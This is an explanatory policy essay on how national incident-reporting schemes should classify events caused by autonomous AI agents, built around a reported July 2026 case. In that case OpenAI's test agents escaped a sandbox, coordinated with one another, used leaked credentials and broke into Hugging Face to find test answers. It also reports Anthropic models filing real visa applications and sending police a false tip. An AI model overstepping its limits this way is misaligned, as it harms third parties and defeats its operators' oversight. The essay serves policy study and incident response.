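# How national incident reporting schemes should classify events involving autonomous AI agents

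## Incident reporting, AI agents and the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

Governments learn of many cyber incidents through government-run reporting schemes, which collect reports on a set form and are mandatory for some organisations and voluntary for others. The form consists of questions, called fields, and most fields have a list of allowed answers, called categories. Most of these forms are designed on the assumption that a person or group is behind any hostile act. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of another company, Hugging Face, without being told to. Since then, national authorities have had the practical problem of how to record such an event so that the record helps both the people responding to it and anyone who later wants to know how often such events happen.

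### What a report is for

Two kinds of public body receive most of the reports. A national computer emergency response team (CERT, also called a CSIRT) collects reports from across a country and helps those affected. A critical-infrastructure regulator oversees companies in sectors such as electricity, water, banking or telecommunications, and can usually compel them to report and penalise them if they do not comply.

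A CERT first uses an incident report to help the organisation that sent it. CERT staff need to know what the intruder reached, whether it still has access and what traces to look for. They need this within hours, so they work from incomplete facts. When the intruder is an AI agent, it is unusually useful to know who is running it. If the operator is a company, the CERT can phone and ask it to switch the agent off, which it cannot do with a criminal gang.

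The CERT also uses reports to warn others. Thailand's national team, ThaiCERT, issued such a warning, *Hugging Face, Major Open-Source AI Platform, Hacked by Automated AI Agent* (2026), dated 21 July. It attributed the hack to an automated agent in the headline but referred to "the attackers" in the text. On the same date, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own and had been taking a test. The technical advice in a warning may still be sound despite a mistake like that, but readers who think a gang is responsible will expect it to choose further victims for the reasons a gang would have.

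A regulator reading a report has other questions, chiefly whether the company met its security duties and whether it reported in time. Authorities can also act against the organisation that caused an incident, as well as the one that suffered it. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reported for the Associated Press that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the July events. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards, and he wants a court to order changes and take away the profits OpenAI made by doing so. OpenAI's spokesperson answered that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Bonta is not a sector regulator, and his suit is based on public nuisance law rather than a reporting duty.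 Still, a case like this cannot begin until somebody has established which organisation was running the agent, and much of it will depend on what that organisation knew beforehand.

The last use of classification is counting, which is the easiest to neglect because nobody needs the totals while handling an incident. A CERT that wants to know whether incidents involving AI agents are becoming more common will count its records by category. If the form has no category for such an event, the person filling it in picks the nearest one or ticks "other", and the event is counted as something else. Language models make it easy to reread thousands of free-text descriptions and correct some of these records, but they cannot recover a fact that nobody wrote down. Adding the missing field two years later helps little, because there will be no earlier figures to compare with the new ones.

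At present, people outside government do much of this counting by hand. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, has documented 44 incidents in which the big developers' agents did something their users had not wanted, escaped from a test or made up results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants the companies to track such events systematically. Its list is good evidence that the July intrusion was not an isolated case, but the total is hard to use as a statistic because faking a result and breaking into a stranger's server each count as one incident, and a CERT deals only with the second.

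### The agent and the organisations around it

An AI model is a program trained on large amounts of data. By itself, it only turns an input into an output. An AI agent is a model combined with software and tools that let it take many steps towards a goal. It can run a command, read the result and choose the next command, repeating this for hours or days.

Incident reports need to distinguish between a model and an agent because the same model can behave very differently inside different agents. After the intrusion, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure when given the kind of task it faced in July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), this tendency can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's software and standing instructions. A report that names only the model therefore leaves out much of the system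 that acted.

Incidents involving an AI agent have three roles to identify, which are the developer, the operator and the affected organisation. The developer is the organisation that trained the model. The operator is the organisation or person that was running the agent when the event occurred. If a hospital runs an agent on a model it rents from an AI company, the hospital is the operator and the AI company is the developer. In the July 2026 intrusion, OpenAI was both developer and operator. The affected organisation owns the systems, data or services that the agent reached or harmed. It usually files the report, and often knows the least about the agent.

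### From a test to a break-in

OpenAI measures how well its models can attack computer systems before it decides what safeguards they need. In one of its tests, ExploitGym, an agent must find a flaw in a piece of software and exploit it to retrieve a hidden string of characters. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, without the filters that block dangerous cyber work in its commercial products, because it wanted to see the most the models could do.

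According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, two models took part in the intrusion. An internal research model, trained for persistence and collaboration among agents, did most of it. Only a small number of OpenAI staff used this model, and the company did not intend to release it. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells, which ran with reduced safeguards in the intrusion.

Many of the tasks were very hard, and some may have had no known solution. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before July. Those 198 account for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident, so the trouble came overwhelmingly from agents that were stuck.

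There had been signs since May, when agents in training runs that OpenAI had meant to keep apart began leaving messages for one another in a shared software store. On 26 May some reached the internet, and an internal team noticed at around that time. On 27 June a monitoring alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff judged that it could continue. By 4 July the agents' activity had knocked the store out of service. OpenAI opened a security incident, made repairs, and resumed the cyber evaluations on 7 July.

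By 8 July agents had regained access to the public internet by exploiting weaknesses in software that OpenAI hosted inside its research environment. Some of them inferred that Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish AI models and datasets, might hold the solutions to their tasks. On 9 July agents took control of an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal and used it as their base outside OpenAI. The next day one agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset. On 11 July agents ran their first commands on Hugging Face's production servers, and they spread from there until 13 July.

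Hugging Face was the main victim, but the agents also used property belonging to at least one other organisation. The table draws on OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's findings.

| Owner | What the agents did | What the investigations found untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Ran code on 41 production dataset workers, took full control of at least one production machine, obtained production credentials, downloaded four private code repositories, read five customer datasets | Public models, datasets, hosted applications and published packages |
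| A customer of Modal | Took control of the customer's application and launched the intrusion from it | Modal's own platform |
| An account holder at a service that OpenAI calls Organization 1 | Stored and staged files in the account | The service's systems and data beyond that account |
| OpenAI | Gained administrator access to parts of its research infrastructure | Customer data and the working of its products |

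The agents had administrator-level access to several clusters of Hugging Face's machines, but the only customer records they read were the five datasets and some operational data about search queries. The datasets' names and files suggest a connection with ExploitGym or a related test, CyberGym, according to the Hugging Face timeline that the security writer Schneier (2026) quoted at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. The limited data and its apparent link to these tests fit the explanation both companies give, that the agents were trying to cheat on a test. A form that measures severity by the number of customers affected would rate the event as small despite the level of access.

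The size of the event depends on what is counted. Hugging Face first reported more than 17,000 logged events, and its later reconstruction recovered about 17,600 actions, most of which achieved nothing. Those actions span four and a half days, from 9 to 13 July, because they include the preparations at the outside base. The agents were inside Hugging Face for roughly two and a half days, according to a timeline extract that skybrian collected in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face referred to "an autonomous AI agent", but an outside review later found that roughly 700 agents had attacked the company directly and that about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Someone filling in an incident form could therefore truthfully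 give the number of attackers as 1, about 700 or about 1,200.

### How the operator came to light

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing whose agent was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the campaign to an autonomous agent system running on an unknown model. By then the company had called in forensic specialists and reported the matter to law enforcement. It guessed that the model might be a commercial one whose safeguards somebody had broken, or an openly downloadable one with no restrictions. Both guesses were reasonable, but they assumed that an attacker had chosen the target and did not allow for the possibility that the intrusion came from a model being tested by its own developer.

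On 17 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged odd activity on the company's research network, where agents, some running on another unreleased model, were gaining administrator access to OpenAI's machines. OpenAI began stopping the evaluation that afternoon, but at first saw no link with Hugging Face. It made the connection on 20 July, when responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own investigation. Hugging Face's records also contained the address of an OpenAI server.

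OpenAI (2026) publicly linked its models to the intrusion on 21 July. *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, a commentary from the SANS Internet Storm Center, says that "two disclosures, five days apart, described the same intrusion from opposite ends." If both companies had filed reports with a CERT on 19 July, the CERT would have held one record of an outside attack by unknown persons and another of a test gone wrong, with nothing on either form to show that they described the same event. This example does not assume that the law required either company to file.

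The public account kept changing. OpenAI's first statement described the stronger of its two models as "pre-release"; a week later the company said it was a research prototype it had never planned to release. Hugging Face published its technical reconstruction on 27 July, then corrected the length of the campaign and the description of the datasets, and on 30 July corrected its account of which third parties had been involved. Dubach traces these corrections in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* and thinks the limited certainty of the first notice was right for its date, which seems fair. But a reporting scheme that closes its record with the first notice will be wrong about the most important facts. In this case, the operator was not named until five days after the first public notice, and the number of agents did not emerge until late August.

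Almost everything known about the event comes from the two companies, and the SANS commentary advised readers in July to treat OpenAI's version with suspicion because a frightening story about a model also advertises it. Since then, Hugging Face has reconstructed the intrusion from its own logs and those it recovered from the agents' outside base, and its findings agree with OpenAI's on the main course of events. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) provides an outside review. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and they spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. They state that their review covers 26 June to 13 July, while Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that it covered 7 to 13 July,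 at OpenAI's request. Both periods exclude the first signs in May and the events of 19 July on OpenAI's own network, for which OpenAI is the main source.

### What the case leaves a form to ask

People who agreed on the facts still classified the event differently. The programmer Willison (2026) called it an "accidental cyberattack" in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*. The security company Recorded Future published *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*. OpenAI concluded that agents' actions do not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. Much of the disagreement comes from using one label to cover four separate facts: whose agent it was, who had permitted its actions, what stage the model was at, and how autonomously the agent acted.

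For five days after the first public notice, nobody could say whose agent it was. In this case, one organisation was both the developer and the operator. With a rented or freely downloaded model, these would be separate parties, and the affected organisation might learn the identity of only one of them, or neither.

The models "were told to hack", according to KQED, a Californian public broadcaster, but nobody had told them to break into another company. OpenAI had authorised attacks on the test's own targets, without any authorisation from Hugging Face. *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, nevertheless saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. A category for malicious acts therefore fits the intrusion but misdescribes OpenAI. The agents' written reasoning further complicates classification.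 One agent paused because it had no authority to touch Hugging Face's real systems, then resumed when another agent posted the word "GO". Others declined to take part.

The stage of development is hard to classify. Everything in July happened during an internal evaluation, but the messages between agents had begun in training, and one of the two models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also a commercial product at the time. If a form had a field for whether the model had been released, the correct answer would be yes for GPT-5.6 Sol and no for the research model. Neither answer would show that the agents were being tested with reduced safeguards.

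Hugging Face found that no human had directed the individual steps, and Recorded Future places the agents at the highest level of its autonomy scale. But people had set the goal, chosen which safeguards to leave off and, on 27 June, looked at an alert and let the run continue. OpenAI had designed the agents to work unsupervised inside a sandbox, on separate tasks, and they acted much more independently than that in July. If a reporting form has a single box for autonomy, readers cannot tell whether the entry describes the autonomy the agents were designed to have or the autonomy they exercised.

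## The threat actor in existing cyber incident taxonomies

Most incident forms are based on a taxonomy, an agreed list of incident types, and most cyber taxonomies include a threat actor, the person or group responsible for a hostile act. The concept suited the people who first needed such lists. For example, Europol's *Common Taxonomy for Law Enforcement and The National Network of CSIRTs* (2017) exists to help CERTs and public prosecutors work with the police on criminal investigations, which need a suspect. In Luxembourg, CIRCL's *Taxonomy* defines incident classification as the classification of the "method(s) used by an attacker".

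Current schemes vary widely in how much they depend on the threat actor. Some never require the reporting organisation to say who was responsible, while others offer a list of motives, so the wording of individual fields matters. A simple test is to ask what a clerk at an affected organisation could have entered knowing only what Hugging Face knew on 16 July 2026, when it had found an autonomous agent in its systems but did not know whose it was.

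### CIRCIA and CISA's reporting form

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), a 2022 US law, will require companies in critical-infrastructure sectors to report substantial cyber incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. CISA has to write a detailed rule before the duty takes effect. It published a proposal in April 2024, missed the legal deadline of October 2025 and then aimed for September 2026, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September*. The final text went to the White House for review on 1 October. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, reported that it was still pending on 10 November. Such a review can take up to 90 days, according to Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026), in *CISA Town Halls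 Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, so it could last until the end of December.

The law firm Wiley points out in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* that the draft final rule is not public. Outsiders can therefore examine only the 2024 wording, which CISA may have changed since. CISA (2024) noted in its overview of the proposal that the requirements are not binding until the final rule takes effect. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA.

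The proposed reporting threshold hardly depends on a threat actor. CISA's *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024) defines a cyber incident as "an occurrence that actually jeopardizes, without lawful authority," an information system or the information on it. An incident is substantial if it causes a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, a serious impact on the safety and resilience of operations, or a disruption of business or services. These effects count "regardless of cause". Unauthorised access also counts if it came through a compromised hosting provider or supply chain. An intrusion by an AI agent that nobody had told to break in would meet this threshold as easily as one by a criminal gang.

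The assumption of a human attacker appears in the required contents of the report. The company has to give the categories of information that an "unauthorized person or persons" obtained, and identifying information, with all available contact details, for "each actor reasonably believed by the covered entity to be responsible". An AI agent has no contact details, though its operator does. A clerk who later learned the operator's name could enter it here, but the record would then describe a company whose test had gone wrong in the same terms as an extortionist. The clerk could instead enter the model's name, which would identify the developer but perhaps not the operator. It is unclear from the field's wording which name belongs there.

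A company only has to supply the information available, so on 16 July the clerk would have left the actor's identity blank. Readers normally take a blank to mean that investigators have not yet found the attacker, and they cannot tell from it that there may be no human attacker.

CISA requires a company to promptly file a supplemental report when substantial new or different information becomes available. Agent incidents will often need one. Even if the 72 hours had started only when Hugging Face went public on 16 July, they would have run out on 19 July, the day before OpenAI connected its test with the break-in. But the duty to supplement ends once the company tells CISA that the incident is over and fully resolved. A company that had cleaned its servers and closed its report by early August would not have had to pass on anything from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August.

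The reporting duty also falls only on the organisation that experiences the incident. An operator whose agent harms only a third party's systems would have no incident of its own to report, even though it holds the agent's logs and knows who approved the run.

CISA released a new version of its existing reporting form on 9 November, nearly four months after the Hugging Face intrusion. According to Mascellino, it has questions on whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider threat, and uses the terms of MITRE ATT&CK, a framework for describing adversary behaviour. Malware, social engineering and hacking are methods, but an insider is a kind of person, and agents are hard to fit into that category. When agents gained administrator access to OpenAI's research machines on 19 July, they were already inside the company's network and working for it.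 A clerk at OpenAI could reasonably have chosen "insider threat" for that event, and a clerk at Hugging Face could have chosen "hacking". CISA hopes the new form will help it connect activity that would otherwise look like separate incidents, but these two answers would have made the connection harder to see.

### NIS2 and the European reference taxonomy

Article 23 of NIS2, the European Union's 2022 cybersecurity directive, requires an organisation to send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident. Where applicable, the warning must indicate whether the organisation suspects an unlawful or malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries. The organisation must send a fuller notification within 72 hours of becoming aware of the incident, and a final report within a month of that notification. The final report must include the type of threat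 or root cause that probably triggered the incident.

On 16 July it was sensible to answer "yes" to the question about malice, because an unknown intruder had taken control of production machines and an authority deciding whether to warn others should treat that as hostile. Correcting that answer later is difficult. Hugging Face's chief executive saw no malicious intent at OpenAI, and a court would have to decide whether an intrusion is unlawful when no person intended it. But changing the answer to "no" would be worse than leaving it as "yes", because it would group the break-in with power cuts and failed software updates.

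The final report ought to clear this up, but the usual list of root causes is not much help. The NIS Cooperation Group, which brings together EU member states, the European Commission and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has a common taxonomy for coordinating the response to large-scale incidents. Its root causes are system failures, natural phenomena, human errors, malicious actions and third-party failures. Four of the five could be defended for the July intrusion. OpenAI's sandbox failed (system failure), its staff let a run continue after an alert (human error), agents broke into servers (malicious action), and from Hugging Face's perspective the incident began at another company (third-party failure).

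Many European CERTs use a different taxonomy, often together with a severity scale, according to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. TF-CSIRT's *Reference Security Incident Taxonomy Task Force* reports that CERT staff who met in The Hague in May 2017 concluded that they urgently needed a fixed reference. Their forum, TF-CSIRT, and ENISA then set up a working group, which developed the taxonomy from an older scheme.

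CERT.at's *Events Taxonomy*, the version in use at Austria's national CERT, has eleven classes, most with several types, but no field for the actor. The attacker appears only in some of the descriptions, such as the one for privileged account compromise, which says "the attacker has gained administrative privileges". That description still works if "agent" replaces "attacker". The July intrusion fits this type well, and it would also fit system compromise or unauthorised access to information.

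A few types do depend on intent, and the taxonomy is less useful for these. Sabotage covers "intentional actions" that "maliciously" threaten or damage a system in order to disrupt a service. By 4 July, OpenAI's agents had put the company's shared software store out of action, apparently as a side effect of using it to exchange messages. This was neither sabotage nor quite a misconfiguration, which leaves "outage", a type whose examples are air-conditioning failure and natural disaster.

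### VERIS and the electricity sector

The American telecommunications company Verizon created the Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing (VERIS) and uses it for an annual study of data breaches. Of the taxonomies considered here, it describes the actor in the most detail. An analyst records each incident's actors, their actions, the assets involved and how the incident affected them. An actor can be external to the affected organisation, internal or a partner, and has a motive such as money, espionage, ideology, a grudge or fun. The analyst can also mark the motive as unknown, or as not applicable if the act was unintentional. VERIS has a separate category of actions for errors.

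In VERIS, the July intrusion is easy to classify as "external" and "hacking", but its motive is hard to classify. "Unknown" was right on 16 July. By the end of the month, investigators could say that the agents were after the answers to a test, and the closest option on the list is "other". "Not applicable" would suggest an accident, yet the agents looked for credentials, found them and used them. VERIS covers deliberate acts with motives and mistakes without them. In this case the agents acted deliberately but the company running them did not intend a break-in, and a single actor with a single motive cannot represent both.

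Electricity companies in North America must report cyber incidents under CIP-008, one of the mandatory standards that the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets for the main power grids. CIP-008 defines a cyber security incident as a malicious act or suspicious event that compromises, or attempts to compromise, certain protected grid systems. Companies must report the functional impact, the attack vector and the level of intrusion achieved or attempted, as far as they know them. Many of the same companies also file Form OE-417 with the US Department of Energy, on which they choose a cause from a list that includes cyber events, physical attacks, vandalism and bad weather. CISA proposes to use these duties as one way to decide which electricity companies CIRCIA covers.

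The category "suspicious event" is useful because the clerk doesn't have to decide whether there was malice, and an unexplained agent in a grid control system is certainly suspicious. NERC's definition also covers attempts, whereas CISA reads CIRCIA as requiring actual harm. But neither the NERC standard nor the OE-417 form has a category for who was running an agent or what its task was, so the clerk would have to think of including this information in the written description.

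### The same intrusion in each scheme

The table lists the most likely entries under each scheme for an intrusion like the one in July. It assumes that the scheme covers the affected organisation and that nobody yet knows whose agent was responsible.

| Scheme | Likely entry | What a later reader could not tell |
|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA proposal | Substantial loss of confidentiality; techniques listed; actor's identity blank | Whether the blank stands for an unidentified gang or an agent that nobody had directed to break in |
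| CISA's form of November 2026 | Hacking techniques, described in ATT&CK terms | Who was running the agent and for what purpose |
| NIS2 early warning | Unlawful or malicious act suspected | Whether the event was a crime or an escaped test |
| European reference taxonomy | Intrusions: privileged account compromise | Anything about the actor |
| VERIS | External actor, motive unknown; hacking | That the agent's goal and its operator's goal differed |
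| NERC's CIP-008 | Suspicious event; attack vector; level of intrusion | Whether the grid was the target or merely on the agent's way to something else |

Each of these entries is defensible given what the clerk knew. But if the operator later comes forward, the clerk can rewrite the description but has no suitable category to assign, so the event still counts as an ordinary hack.

### The "Test" class and the good-faith exclusion

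If the operator does come forward and explains that its agent was taking a test, a clerk would make the record worse by applying either of two existing provisions, even though both seem designed for this case.

The European taxonomy has a class called "Test", described only as "Meant for testing." It is for dummy records that CERT staff send through their software to check that it works. The description could mislead, but the rest of CERT.at's list makes the meaning fairly clear. Scanning another organisation's systems for weaknesses has its own type under information gathering, which expressly includes "testing processes to gather information on hosts, services and accounts". Tests that touch real systems therefore belong with the other hostile or unwanted activity. Classifying the July intrusion as "Test" would do more harm than choosing a slightly wrong type of intrusion, because a CERT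 has every reason to leave dummy records out of its statistics, and a break-in that reached production servers would disappear from the count.

CISA's proposal for implementing CIRCIA excludes any incident that somebody causes "in good faith" while doing what the information system's owner or operator specifically asked for. "Operator" here means whoever runs the computer system, not the AI agent. CISA's examples include a contractor who misconfigures a client's device and a penetration test, in which a company asks specialists to attack it, that accidentally causes real damage. An owner cannot authorise such research after the incident has been discovered.

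OpenAI had requested the July test on its own systems, but neither Hugging Face nor the Modal customer had requested a test. On the natural reading, the exclusion does not apply, so a covered company in Hugging Face's position would have to report. CISA's template for outside security researchers, which the proposal quotes, supports this reading. Under the template, researchers must not "use the exploit to pivot to other systems", and that phrase fairly describes what the agents did.

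CISA's explanation blurs the line in one passage, which says that the request may come from the owner of the system "through which the incident was caused", even when other organisations suffer the effects. In its example, a cloud provider authorises a penetration test on its own systems, and the test accidentally takes down a service that customers rely on. Neither the provider nor the customers would have to report. A developer's lawyer could make only a poor argument that the sandbox was the system through which the July incident was caused and that Hugging Face was merely downstream. The customers in CISA's example lose a service because the tested system fails, whereas agents broke into Hugging Face's own machines, which were never part of the test.

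However, the example as written does seem to cover one kind of agent incident. If a cloud company tested an agent against its own platform and the agent knocked out a hospital's records system hosted there, the hospital would probably have no duty to report. CISA could close that gap in the final rule by applying the exclusion only if the owner of each system that suffers a reportable effect has given permission.

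*Taxonomy for Computer Security Incidents* has already proposed a threat actor without malice. It added "security scan" to the attackers in an earlier CERT taxonomy, to cover penetration tests that contractors carry out on request and within strict limits. This category would fit OpenAI's test as planned, but not once agents had left the sandbox and begun attacking other organisations.

### The case for leaving the forms alone

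There is a serious argument against adding new fields. Responders who find an intruder on a server have to isolate the machine, replace the credentials and fix the vulnerability whether the intruder is a person or an AI agent, and a form that records effects and techniques gives them the information they need.

CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks*, an alert issued on 30 November 2026, is good evidence for this view. It covers hacking toolkits, such as ARTEX, in which AI agents carry out stages of an attack. CISA had responded to numerous incidents involving these toolkits at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical-infrastructure organisations. It concluded that the toolkits "do not change the tactics, techniques, and procedures" of threat actors, or the vulnerabilities they target. They change the speed of attacks and the number of organisations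 an attacker can reach. Most of CISA's advice, such as exposing fewer systems to the internet, installing updates promptly and dividing networks into segments, would have been sound ten years ago.

Otto (2026), in *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks*, reports that alerts from Swiss, Italian and German authorities also describe familiar attacks that move faster and reach further. Zurier (2026), in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*, quotes several security executives who agree that the entry points have not changed. One of them, Harry Thomas of the security company Frenos, says that if the FBI sees the same thing at three companies, the fourth should hear about it while there is still time to act. Most of these executives sell security products, but their claims about the techniques go no further than those of the agencies.

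The argument applies even to the July break-in. The agents used leaked credentials and a hijacked third-party application, both ordinary means of intrusion, and Hugging Face stopped them without knowing whose agents they were.

CISA had already reasoned similarly in the CIRCIA proposal. Congress had told it to consider the sophistication or novelty of an attacker's tactics when deciding which incidents to cover, but the agency decided that neither should affect the threshold. This was partly because a crude method that causes serious harm also deserves a warning, and partly because the affected organisation may not know how novel the tactics were when it reports. The second reason applies especially to AI agents. An affected organisation may be unable to tell whether it is dealing with an agent, so the duty to report should not depend on that.

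Extra questions also take time to answer, and companies are already asking CISA for fewer. At the agency's public meetings on CIRCIA in June 2026, participants objected to the amount of information due within 72 hours, and some warned that the rule could bring CISA too many reports of little value. Fein and colleagues think the agency may be willing to require less information in reports. Anyone who proposes a field on AI agents will therefore be asking for a new question while most of the pressure is to cut existing ones.

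The change could still take little work. Under CISA's proposal, the agency may require "any other data or information" through its web form, so it could add a question without rewriting any definitions, and a company could leave the answer for a supplemental report. Other US agencies might then copy the field, because CISA would accept a report made to another agency in place of its own only if the two contain substantially similar information, which it would generally judge by comparing their fields. In Europe, contributors can propose a change in the reference taxonomy's public files, and TF-CSIRT adopts it if the group reaches consensus at its next meeting.

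The case for leaving the reporting forms unchanged is persuasive for incident response. It justifies a reporting threshold based on effects and sending the same defensive advice to everyone. It does not extend much further, because CISA's alert covers only part of the problem. The alert's title refers to malicious use, and its conclusion about techniques concerns threat actors who have adopted a new tool. An agent that breaks into a system while its own operator is testing it may use the same techniques, but no such threat actor is behind it.

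A list of techniques gives only part of the cause. Patching a server at Hugging Face closes one way in but does not address why the agents tried, which was due to unsolved tasks, reduced safeguards and a leaky sandbox at another company. A regulator also cannot tell from the techniques which organisation to question, since stolen credentials look the same in a log whether a gang or a developer's agent used them.

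The loss is greatest for anyone tracking a trend. CISA has described the incidents involving agentic toolkits only as "numerous", and a spokesperson declined to say exactly how many federal agencies they had affected (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies*). CISA may well have a better count than it publishes, but even an exact count by technique would combine break-ins that criminals ordered with break-ins that nobody ordered. If the police shut down several gangs in a year when agents escaped from developers' tests more often, the total might not change.

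## Cyber incidents, AI incidents and control incidents

A CERT needs a term for break-ins that nobody ordered before it can count them separately from those that criminals ordered. Three US agencies supplied one, "control incident", in October 2026. Two older terms also cover parts of what happened in July. A cybersecurity incident involves damage or danger to a computer system, and an AI incident involves harm to people, their rights or their property. Several laws now require AI companies to report incidents. Most use some version of the harm-based definition, and the definition in a law largely determines which events a government learns about.

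### Three definitions

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes its definition of a cybersecurity incident from federal law. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) gives it in full in a footnote. The definition covers any occurrence that "actually or imminently jeopardizes, without lawful authority," the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or an information system. It also covers violations, or imminent threats of violation, of the law or of an organisation's security or acceptable-use policies. It applies whether a person or a program was responsible.

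The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defined an AI incident in 2024 as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harms it lists are injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. If the harm could plausibly follow but has not happened, the event is an "AI hazard". The definition applies whether or not security was breached, and whether or not the AI did what its owner wanted.

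The term "control incident" comes from *Key Practices*, a set of ten voluntary practices that NIST and CISA wrote with the National Security Agency (NSA) for organisations that train or test AI agents. The full term is "SI control incident", because US documents of that month use "super intelligence", or SI, for what most people call AI. *Key Practices* defines it as an event in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise limits the operator set, either to define the task or to keep humans in charge. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it, which excludes most hijackings by outsiders. The event may happen during development, evaluation or ordinary use, and it counts even if it affects nobody outside the operator.

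According to NIST, NSA and CISA, a system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident, while an AI system is the source of a control incident. The July intrusion was both, because OpenAI's agents were the source and Hugging Face's servers were the target. The agencies also give examples of control incidents that need not involve a cyberattack, such as agents moving physical machinery, contacting outsiders or making payments without authorisation.

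The difference between source and target also determines who can recognise each kind of incident. On 16 July, Hugging Face could establish from its own logs that it had suffered a cybersecurity incident, but not that there had been a control incident, because that depended on what the agents had been told to do, which only OpenAI, their operator, knew. A CERT that collects reports only from affected organisations can record a suspicion that an agent was acting without instructions, but to confirm it, the CERT needs a report from the operator and a way to link it to the affected organisation's report.

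The two types can also occur inside one organisation. When agents gained administrator access to OpenAI's research machines on 19 July, the company was both the source and the target. Under NIST's definition, an agent causes a cybersecurity incident even if it only breaks its operator's security policy. A form that makes the clerk choose between "cybersecurity incident" and "control incident" will therefore lose information. Separate yes-or-no fields for each would avoid this.

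### Where the definitions part

An episode at the AI developer Anthropic shows why the cyber definition is not enough. Anthropic was testing a model on a practice copy of a US government form. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and the rest in August. The department processed none of them and said its systems had never been compromised. Separately, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that an Anthropic model sent police in Philadelphia a false tip about a homicide.

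The table applies the three definitions to these events and the July intrusion. The last two rows are typical cases rather than particular events.

| Event | Cybersecurity incident? | AI incident (OECD)? | Control incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Yes | Arguable | Yes |
| Anthropic's test model files visa applications | Probably not | Probably not | Yes |
| An Anthropic model sends police a false homicide tip | Probably not | Arguable | Yes |
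| Criminals direct an agent to shut down a hospital's records | Yes | Yes | No |
| A hiring program works as built and rejects women | No | Yes | No |

A CERT would have little reason to record the visa applications, since the form was open to the public and the website worked as intended. A strict reader could call them a breach of the site's acceptable-use policy, but that would group them with employees' misuse of office computers. Yet in both the visa applications and the July intrusion, an agent met an obstacle during a test and turned to a real system belonging to somebody else. Measuring how often agents do this requires counting both events, and "control incident" is the only category that clearly covers both.

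Analysts could reasonably disagree about whether the July intrusion was an AI incident. Nobody was hurt and no critical service stopped. But agents downloaded four private code repositories, which might infringe intellectual property rights, and Hugging Face had to pay for a clean-up, which might count as harm to property.

The definition of a control incident has its own weaknesses. NIST, NSA and CISA do not say how serious an action must be to count as "significant", and they leave a severity scale to future work. Until they settle on one, comparisons between companies' incident totals will be unreliable. The definition also depends on limits the operator chose, so a company that sets few limits could report few incidents. The agencies partly address this by including implicit limits, such as a ban on breaking into other companies, which no operator should need to write down. But somebody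 then has to work out what the operator would have forbidden if asked, and the operator has an interest in the answer.

The vocabulary may also change. In November NIST published a report on a workshop it held in May with more than 400 participants. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the report covers "SI incidents" in a much wider sense, including attacks on AI systems and harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. NIST lists updating its main guidelines on responding to cyber incidents as a future task. If a reporting scheme adopts the wider term, it will put stolen models and escaped models in the same category.

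### Near misses

*Key Practices* defines a near miss as an occurrence that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so. A clear example would be an agent that, without being told to, tries to log in to an outside company's system with an expired password.

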